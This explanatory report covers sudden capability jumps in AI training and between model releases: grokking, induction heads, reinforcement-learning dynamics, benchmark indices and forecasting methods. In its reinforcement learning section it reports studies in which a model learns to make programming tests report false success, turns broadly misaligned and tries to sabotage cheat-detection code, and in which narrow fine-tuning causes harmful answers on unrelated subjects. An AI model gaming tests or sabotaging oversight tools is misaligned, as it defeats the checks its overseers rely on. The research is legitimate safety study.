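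The researchers gave each model a single test example, such as a list of numbers that begins to repeat, and looked for the earliest checkpoint that ranked the correct token first. Models of the same size acquired the ability at widely different times. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten models at each of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter sizes did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

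Pass-or-fail scoring does not explain the suddenness, because the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. These checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 per cent of the run. A jump at step 50,000 would have taken at most 2 per cent as long as the training before it, a far smaller share than for any of the transitions in grokking, BERT or induction heads.

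Some of this abruptness comes from testing on a single example. Baherwani and colleagues used one because a model becomes able to solve different examples of the same task at slightly different times. Its score on a test of many examples would therefore rise somewhat more gradually, which is closer to what a user would notice.

To find the cause of the jumps, they compared the last checkpoint before each one with the first checkpoint after it. They transplanted attention patterns from the later model into the earlier one, leaving its other parameters unchanged. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. For the repeated list, these included heads that attend to the previous token and heads that copy. The rest of the earlier network was evidently almost able to do the task, and lacked only the right attention patterns.

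They checked this in an artificial task where they knew the correct attention patterns. A small transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each from a different set of three input bits. Its total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and they traced one drop to learning the pattern for a single output bit. When they built in a bias towards the correct patterns, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. With only 16 things to learn, the individual steps remained visible in the total loss, as the averaging argument implies.

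Averaging over runs hides sudden jumps, just as averaging over skills does. If ten models each acquire an ability suddenly but at different times, their average score climbs gradually. A company that trains its largest model only once sees one of these sudden curves, not the gradual average. In these experiments, however, chance mattered most for models barely large enough for the task. A frontier model would probably learn a simple copying task reliably and early, but chance might matter more for abilities at the limit of what it can learn. No one has yet repeated a frontier training run ten times to test this.

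### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

Two studies looked for something like grokking in pretraining, where models are trained on most of their text only about once. Both found a delay, but a delayed change is not necessarily abrupt.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and treated a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. They compared the timing with benchmark results in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialised knowledge. Different groups of text reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later. This delay was longer for groups that the model memorised late. The researchers describe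 the effect as local because the whole model never passed through one transition.

Their graphs of matched groups show test accuracy jumping, but the method guarantees this. The researchers grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so it got every question in a group wrong at the checkpoint before and right from then on. The length of the delay is more informative than the steepness of the jump. Ten checkpoints are also too few to distinguish a sudden change from one that took a tenth of the run.

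Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise different objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the improvement might not come from pretraining alone. They also had no separate set of unseen examples.

Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested the models' grammar on the sentence pairs in BLiMP. For each pair, they identified the short phrase that contains the grammatical contrast. They then grouped the pairs by whether that exact phrase appeared in the text the model had been trained on. A model that had learned only phrases should do well only on pairs whose phrase appeared in that text, while a model that had learned the rule should do well on both groups.

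For five grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases before they reached it on pairs with unfamiliar ones. A sixth showed no delay. To rule out an accident of how they had divided the pairs, the researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 random divisions of the same sizes for each dataset and run. Since they had selected phenomena that the models learned neither too early nor too late, the result doesn't show how common the delay is across grammar, let alone across other abilities. Muckatira and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar phrase can still follow a familiar rule.

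The delay between memorising and generalising may shrink when there is more to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain grokking in small transformers as a race between memorising the examples and finding the general rule. If memorising is slower, the network generalises without a delay. Larger networks memorise faster, so grokking begins above a certain size, but larger sets of examples take longer to memorise. They used division modulo a prime number, where a larger prime gives more examples, and fitted formulas for both times on primes up to 139. The formulas predicted that above a prime of about 168, no size of network would grok consistently. For primes 197 and 199, no size they tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

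If the same race takes place in language models, their vast training sets should mean that they tend to generalise common patterns immediately, with delays only for patterns that depend on a few memorable phrases. That would fit the local delays in both pretraining studies. It would also make a single sudden, network-wide switch from memory to general reasoning less likely than the planner scenario in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* assumes.

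### Skills that are small in the loss and large in their effects

Even if every transition after the first few is invisible in the loss, some of them could still be important, because the loss weights a skill by how often it helps to predict text. Suppose a model needs a skill once in every 10 million tokens, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls by 3.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000004. The average would fall by the same amount whether the skill was knowing one more fact about a minor football club or noticing a kind of security flaw that nobody else can find.

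A sum of many sudden contributions is smooth only if no single contribution makes up a large part of it. This condition can hold for the loss but fail for economic value or danger. A model's usefulness across thousands of different jobs is likely to rise smoothly, for much the same reason as its loss. Its ability to carry out one dangerous project could jump if the project needs ten skills and the model, which already has nine, suddenly gains the tenth. Similarly, suddenly gaining research judgement, the missing ability in AI research, could change how fast that research accelerates.

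In the quantization model, the jump in a rare skill also comes late, or not at all if the run ends first. But the developer chooses the training data, and can make the jump come earlier by adding text or tasks that need the skill. The rare skills most likely to appear during a run are therefore ones the developer is trying to produce, which gives it a reason to measure them directly instead of relying on the loss.

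The forum post *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, which proposes a way to detect transitions during training, claims that most of the risk from AI lies in sudden, unwanted changes, either during training or in a finished model's behaviour. Critics of this research programme conjecture instead that the behaviours people care about are spread across a large fraction of a network's parameters. Training would then produce each behaviour gradually, or through a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes that average out. On this view, deception or planning would resemble the polygenic predictions in Pythia, and tests at successive checkpoints would show the behaviour growing.

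The critics add that every known transition spans at least about 5 per cent of the training run when steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. In a run of 100,000 steps, this means the step count grows by a factor of at least 1.8 during a transition, so one that began at step 50,000 would last until at least about step 89,000. The jumps in single predictions that Baherwani and colleagues found would be exceptions if they came late in training. The critics' opponents can reply that researchers find large transitions first because they are easiest to see, and that small ones may be common but need better instruments to detect.

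Most of the direct evidence suggests that sudden changes do average out in complicated behaviour, as the critics argue. Most tokens improve at several model sizes, and the Wikipedia predictions that POLCA grouped improved smoothly in total. Abruptness is clearest for narrow operations such as copying, which depend on a few attention heads. But none of these experiments measured planning or deception, and whether those abilities depend on a few parts or on thousands is the same question about the structure of intelligence on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree.

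### Why reinforcement learning may average less

Predicting pretraining text uses nearly every skill a model has, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the tasks the developer has chosen to reward. Fewer skills then contribute to the total, so a change in one should be easier to see. The reward can also make each change more abrupt.

A calculation with a single skill shows why. In it, one adjustable number sets the probability *p* that the model succeeds at a task, following a logistic curve. If training always shows the model the correct answer, as pretraining does, gradient descent moves that number at a speed of 1 − *p*. If the model has to attempt the task itself and is rewarded only for success, the average speed is *p*(1 − *p*). The extra factor of *p* appears because the model learns only from successful attempts, which are rare when *p* is small. The table gives the resulting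 times in arbitrary units.

| Initial success rate | Training signal | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Correct answer shown | 2.5 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 | Reward for success | 95 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Correct answer shown | 4.8 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Reward for success | 1,000 | 27 |

If the model trained on rewards starts with one success in a thousand attempts, it spends 97 per cent of the training time raising its success rate to 10 per cent, and the remaining 3 per cent going from 10 to 90 per cent. This jump can happen without a circuit of interacting parts. Training methods used in practice make it more gradual by giving partial credit or by giving more weight to rare successes. The jump also disappears when pretraining has already made the model reasonably good at the task, because there is then hardly any wait.

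Experiments on hard programming problems show the same pattern. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on families of problems that the initial models failed to solve even with many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, success rose abruptly to near-perfect levels. To help the models learn, the researchers first gave partial credit, since a model that never succeeds gets no signal from a reward for complete success. The problems were synthetic and each family was narrow, so the result concerns a single skill more than a model's overall ability.

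Developers now use rewards to train models on many kinds of task at once, and the average reward can be as smooth as the pretraining loss if the model learns each kind separately. Averaging doesn't smooth out the change when one new behaviour raises the reward on many tasks at once. For example, a model that discovers how to cheat by making any programming test report success, without solving the problem, can collect rewards across a whole collection of programming tasks.

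In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its products. The model learned to cheat, and when its cheating increased sharply during training, so did its scores on every test of misaligned behaviour, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. When the researchers asked the finished model to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

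The timing suggests that cheating caused the wider change, and a further experiment supports this. When the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The trait that spread suddenly was therefore more a disposition than an ability, and how far it spread depended on whether the instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The experiment made an abrupt start more likely than in ordinary training, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats and picked environments where they would work.

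Fine-tuning on narrow data removes most of the averaging too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on harmful advice about a single subject, such as medicine. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one version, the researchers trained only a very small addition to the network, which could change its internal signals along only one direction. That direction rotated sharply over a short stretch of training, and misaligned behaviour emerged in the same stretch. The change in behaviour was clearest when the researchers amplified the addition, so someone who tested only the unamplified model could have dated the change later or thought it was gradual.

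## What a jump between released models measures

When a company releases a model, outsiders compare its test scores with those of the model it replaces. A large difference can come from training, but also from how much computation each model uses per answer, the software around the model, or the time between the two releases.

### Where the extra points come from

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts such differences on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, introduced it in 2025 because a single benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near its maximum. The index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, with at least four per model, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of them. Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are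 meaningful. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends. GPT-4 scored 126 in one edition and 122 in a later one.

A company can gain points with a larger training run, better algorithms or cleaner data. If each point takes about 15 per cent more effective compute, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues used, doubling effective compute by any of these means adds about five points. A seven-point jump needs about 2.7 times the effective compute, but the score doesn't show how much of that increase came from a larger training run rather than better algorithms or cleaner data.

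New training methods can also change how a model answers questions. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Some of their gain came from the training itself and some from the extra computation they used on each question. The two causes are hard to separate because the training taught the models to use that computation.

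A new version of a model can also use more computation when it runs than the previous version did. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests released models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 when both ran at their highest effort setting. One setting lower, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task instead of $3.76 and still scored 65 on the company's index, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 at full effort. A model therefore has several scores, and the size of a jump can depend on which ones are compared. More computation doesn't explain every gain, though. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on an internal test of professional work while producing 22 per cent fewer output tokens.

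The software around a model, often called a harness, determines what the model can see, remember and do. A harness can raise scores without further training, but the gain may be limited to the tasks it was designed for. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in a puzzle game with a harness built by people for that game, and zero in an unfamiliar game.

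Safety filters can have the opposite effect. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that could block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, so part of Fable 5's score came from Opus 4.8.

### Releasing half as often

The interval between releases affects the size of a jump even if nothing else changes. If a developer's models improve at a steady rate,

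*jump = rate of progress × time since the last release.*

If models improve by 14 points a year, a developer that releases every three months makes jumps of 3.5 points, one that releases every six months makes jumps of 7, and one that releases once a year makes a single jump of 14. All three reach the same level by the end of the year, so the developer with the biggest jumps isn't improving any faster than the others. Its customers also spend more of the year using an outdated model.

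Product names can also make progress look more sudden than it was. The score rose by 24 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 points a year, and OpenAI released several models in between. The last of them to set a record, o3-pro, scored 147.5 two months before GPT-5, so users of the best available model saw a rise of 2.5 points.

The industry-wide record rises in smaller steps than any single company's scores. If four equally good developers each released a model every six months, at evenly spaced times, and each improved by 7 points per release, one of them would set a new record about every six and a half weeks, by only 1.75 points. Real developers are less regular, though Globaia counts 12 changes of leader between March 2023 and November 2026.

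Fast progress can look unremarkable when releases are close together. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, which was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Steady progress of 14 points a year would add about 3 points in that time. The size of a jump therefore has to be compared with the gain expected from the earlier trend over the same interval.

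### Measuring a step in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts used this comparison to test 38 technological trends for discontinuities, from building heights to book prices (Grace 2020). The researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record was. They counted jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities and jumps of more than a hundred years as large discontinuities. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

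Ten events, including the invention of nuclear weapons, caused large, robust discontinuities. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Another five events caused robust jumps that put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for the jump to be clearly remarkable.

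About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts had picked many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so Grace treats this share as at best an upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends in the collection had no substantial discontinuity. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

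The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on how researchers extrapolate from earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

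Grace also shows how gradual progress can produce a real jump in a record. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it some six years ahead of the trend set by ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes gradually got faster over the next 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly far enough. When one finally could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

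### The arrival of reasoning models

The o1 models are a good case for this test because they introduced a new method and set a clear record. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from 20 June 2024. On 12 September, 84 days later, o1-preview scored 135.8, a rise of 5.8 points. How much earlier progress that rise equals depends on the rate used. Aigazine, reporting Epoch's data, gives 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards.

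| Rate used for comparison | Points a year | Progress contained in 5.8 points | Lead over the trend after 84 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2024 | 8.1 | 8.5 months | 5.8 months |
| After April 2024 | 15.3 | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |

The smaller o1-mini, released on the same day, scored slightly higher at 136.6. Using that score, the step equals nearly ten months of progress at the older rate. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so the step could equal anywhere from about three to fourteen months of progress at that rate.

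None of these figures comes near ten years. At the older rate, a ten-year discontinuity would need a step of 81 points, but the record rose by only about 52 points in total between GPT-4 and November 2026, so no release in the index's history could have passed the test. This is partly because the threshold was chosen for technologies with decades or centuries of data. A half-year lead, which means little in shipbuilding, could matter a great deal in a field where models go out of date within months.

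The trend after o1 is more informative than the step itself. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, about 5 points above the old trend. If reasoning training had given only a one-time lift, the record would have kept rising at the old rate of 8.1 points a year and reached about 151 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 that month, so faster growth had added nearly 12 points on top of the original step. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which did not have this training, reached 137.6 in February 2025, so models without it took five and a half months to catch up with o1-mini.

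The date of the change is less certain. The statistical break that Epoch AI found in the index falls in April 2024, five months before o1, and the group says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. A 40 per cent acceleration in METR's measurements falls in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up at around that time. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which used WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, which may explain the result. But the test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

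Older technologies also often jumped and then improved faster than before. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, even a small jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

### Time horizons and their upper limit

Other measures give a different picture of the same models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tests each model on tasks with known human times, mostly in software, and fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The longest horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and since 2023 it has doubled every 129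 days, according to Globaia.

The record score on the index rises in a straight line, while the horizon doubles every 129 days, so the same progress looks steady on one graph and explosive on the other. At its recent rate, the index gains about five points in the time the horizon takes to double. On these trends, a jump in the horizon from four hours to eight represents about the same amount of progress as a rise in the index from 155 to 160, although it sounds larger.

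The horizon also depends on how reliable the model has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. The 50 per cent figure was a record, but the 80 per cent figure was about the same as for older models, so someone who needed the work to be right four times out of five would have noticed little change.

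These two figures also show how sensitive the measured horizon is to small changes in success rate. Opus 4.5's odds of success fall from four to one at 27 minutes to even at 4 hours 49 minutes. Task length doubles about 3.4 times between those points, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. If the model had solved 60 per cent of the tasks at the longer length instead of 50 per cent, a curve with the same slope would have given it a horizon of more than nine and a half hours. The upper end of METR's range for the model was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

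The problem gets worse as models improve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so for the best models, the task length at which success drops to half is near the end of the data or beyond it. The estimate then relies on extending the curve, and a few lucky successes can raise it considerably. The 17-hour figure shows that the best model of April 2026 could do very long tasks, but it is a poor measure of how much that model improved on the previous one.

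### A benchmark that went from near zero to 99.9 per cent

The most dramatic jump of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of reasoning. The benchmark places a model in small game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People solved all of the environments without preparation.

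Scores depend on how efficiently a model plays. For each level it completes, it receives

*(moves a person needed ÷ moves the model needed)²,*

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets a quarter of the credit, so halving its moves quadruples its score. This makes the benchmark prone to steep climbs. The table shows the best score at launch and those of three later models, with OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column.

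| Model | Release | Standard test | Test that retains the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Much of the difference comes from what the harness lets a model remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI turned on two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise older material instead of cutting it off, and the score rose by 30.5 points. That is more than the 22.4 points gained by switching to the newer Claude Opus 5 on the official test. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such general-purpose settings as fair if they are available to all users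 and testers report them clearly.

GPT-6 Astra repeated the pattern in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score as 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both tests. This resembles the Atlantic record, because poor memory had limited what the model's reasoning could achieve.

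The harness doesn't explain the whole gain, because scores on the standard test also rose from less than 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in under six months. Some of that rise may come from training aimed at this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of similar games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data specific to such games. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning, and Anthropic has not explained it.

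The index rates those two July models almost equally, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Opus 5 at 161.6. That gap is well within the margin of error, although one model scored almost four times as high as the other on the standard ARC-AGI-3 test. Opus 5 is also only 7 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out five months earlier, and steady progress would have added about 6. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that models gained a particular skill very quickly, but it makes little sense to measure that gain in years of earlier progress because the benchmark had no earlier trend.

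The models' other abilities don't improve at the same rate either. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 89.3 per cent at operating a computer, and the best of the other models 87.2. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, it scores 41.3 per cent and the next best 21.3. A user could see the same release as a small improvement or nearly a doubling, depending on the work.

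### A step or a steeper slope in late 2026

Until the summer of 2026 the index stayed close to its trend. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it rose at 15 points a year. Then Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November. At 14 points a year from GPT-5, the index would have reached about 167.5 by then, so the new record was about 6.5 points, or five and a half months, ahead of that projection. o1-preview had a similar lead over its own earlier trend.

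One record score can't show whether this is a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. If the record goes back to rising 14 points a year, it will be about 181 in May 2027. At twice that rate, it will be 188. Recent models' scores have intervals of about 3 points on either side, so the two paths will be difficult to tell apart for several months.

METR had more data on Anthropic, whose internal records it examined from August to October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80 per cent of its overall estimate of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports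 that METR is confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

The shape of the graph depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that this interpretation fails once the unreleased models are added, because they continue the climb, which looks more like a change of slope.

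A company that is catching up also improves faster than the industry as a whole. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was about 3 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. When METR added other companies' models to the comparison, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic trailed the leaders in 2025, but too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

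The index has further weaknesses as evidence of acceleration. Its tasks are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR itself estimates that overall progress is about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible. METR cannot yet tell whether the pace rose once or whether a feedback loop will keep raising it. According to Globaia, if the pace stays at twice its old rate, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. With a feedback loop, it would bring four to five years' worth, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

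### Leads over rivals, and what a release can't reveal

A new model's lead over its strongest rival matters most for takeoff, and so far rivals have closed such gaps within months. On Epoch's index, the Chinese company DeepSeek passed o1-preview and o1-mini with its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released them. OpenAI already had the full o1 out by then, but Google overtook it with Gemini 2.5 Pro three and a half months after o1's release. In July 2026 the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic were within 2 points of each other, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about 5 points behind the record.

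These gaps fit Christiano's expectation that slightly weaker systems will already be in use when a stronger one arrives. They cover only released models, so a developer's real lead could be larger. Past gaps also can't rule out a larger one if a developer finds a method its rivals don't have. Reasoning models were such a method, but the lead they gave was short.

A released model is only the end point of a training run, so even a large jump between releases doesn't show how abruptly the ability formed during training. A jump doesn't even require training, since GPT-6 Astra had identical parameters in both of its ARC-AGI-3 tests. Where training did cause the gain, measuring finished models more often still doesn't show how the gain happened during the run. METR's data from Anthropic included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026 according to The Indian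 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These models added data on the company's progress between releases, but the fitted slope still measures change from one finished model to another.

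## Whether a sudden change can be forecast

An abrupt change inside a training run is easier to handle if the developer can predict it. If an ability forms in a day, a warning a week before it starts forming would give the developer eight days to take precautions instead of one. Researchers have looked for such warnings in the loss curve, the geometry of a network's parameters, the training settings, and components that form before the ability does.

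### What a useful forecast specifies

A useful forecast names the ability, gives a time for its arrival with a margin of error, and comes early enough to act on. It also needs a known false-alarm rate, because people soon ignore an alarm that often goes off for nothing. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, turns these requirements into a scoring procedure. The event is the first time a model passes a fixed level on a test of the ability, and

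*lead time = step of the event − step of the alarm.*

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that raise an alarm among those that never develop the ability. Some of those runs may lack the ability only because they ended too soon, so their alarms may have been right. Howe therefore also trains blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form because he has removed the data that would teach it or used a network with too few layers. After choosing a forecasting rule, he fixes every number in it, publishes it, and scores it once on new runs.

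The false-alarm rate matters most when the events are rare. Suppose a developer watches for 200 abilities during a run and two appear. If the alarms catch both and have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they also go off for about ten of the other 198, so only two of about twelve alarms are correct.

Some methods use a network's early training to predict what it will do later in the same run. Others use small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do. Developers can make the second kind of forecast before starting an expensive run, but it doesn't predict when during that run a sudden change will happen.

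### Oscillations before grokking

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict early in training whether a network would generalise, to save computation by stopping unpromising runs. They trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tasks such as addition modulo 97. In one run, the network fitted its training equations within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to master unseen ones.

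The training loss of networks that later generalised tended to oscillate. The researchers took the loss curve for the first 400 steps, removed the slow trend, and calculated the energy of the remaining oscillations. They repeated this for many combinations of weight decay and learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the parameters). A map of the energy across these combinations looked similar to a map of the networks' accuracy on unseen equations after 10,000 steps.

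In the example above, a signal at step 400 would come about 6,600 steps before the network generalises. However, it would indicate only whether the network will generalise, not when. Even that is uncertain, because a network that has not generalised by step 10,000 might still do so later. Large learning rates can also increase the oscillations without leading to generalisation. The method would be harder to use on a language model because the loss averages over many skills, and an oscillation would not show which skill was about to change.

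### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure that requires no knowledge of what the network is learning. Near any good setting of the parameters, some small changes raise the loss and others leave it as it was. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much freedom of this kind remains. Take all nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks roughly in proportion to

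*ε^λ.*

Suppose a network has two parameters, and changing either one raises the loss by the square of the change. Then λ is 1, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. If only one parameter affects the loss, λ is 0.5 and the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. A lower coefficient therefore indicates a simpler network, in which the exact parameter values matter less.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text and estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints. They divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, then used separate tests to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

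| Steps | What the model acquired |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |

They found no significant change in the fifth stage. Researchers can use the coefficient to detect a change before they understand the mechanism, which they can't do with restricted and excluded loss, the measures that Nanda and colleagues built for grokking.

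Still, the method finds stages after the fact, because a boundary is a pause between two periods of change and the researchers need the curve on both sides to identify it. The coefficient also doesn't show what has changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to register, so this method could miss a rare but dangerous skill. The coefficient fell during the third stage, meaning the network became simpler, and the researchers know of no theory of neural network development that explains this.

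According to Howe, *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) adapts heat capacity, a quantity from physics, and derives early-warning indicators of sudden changes in four settings, but reports no lead time, margin of error or false-alarm rate.

An unscored indicator can mislead, as Howe found when he tried a related measure on networks that grok. The measure did not require knowing the correct answers, and at first it gave a lead of 34,200 steps. But on new runs it also gave warnings for networks that could not generalise. It had largely been detecting changes he had made to the training set-up.

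### Dating induction heads before training starts

For induction heads, a developer can make a rough forecast before the first training step. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters, varying the batch size (the number of text passages in each step) and the context size (the number of tokens in each passage). They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they located the step at which the best induction head's score began to climb. Across 35 models, the best fit was

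*U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),*

where *U* is the number of steps before induction heads start to form, *B* is the batch size and *C* is the context size. Model size made no measurable difference.

According to the equation, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before induction heads appear by 23 per cent. Each step contains twice as many tokens, however, so the model reads 55 per cent more text. Doubling the context size reduces the steps by 35 per cent and increases the text by 30 per cent. A longer context can therefore make induction heads appear earlier if researchers count steps, but later if they count tokens.

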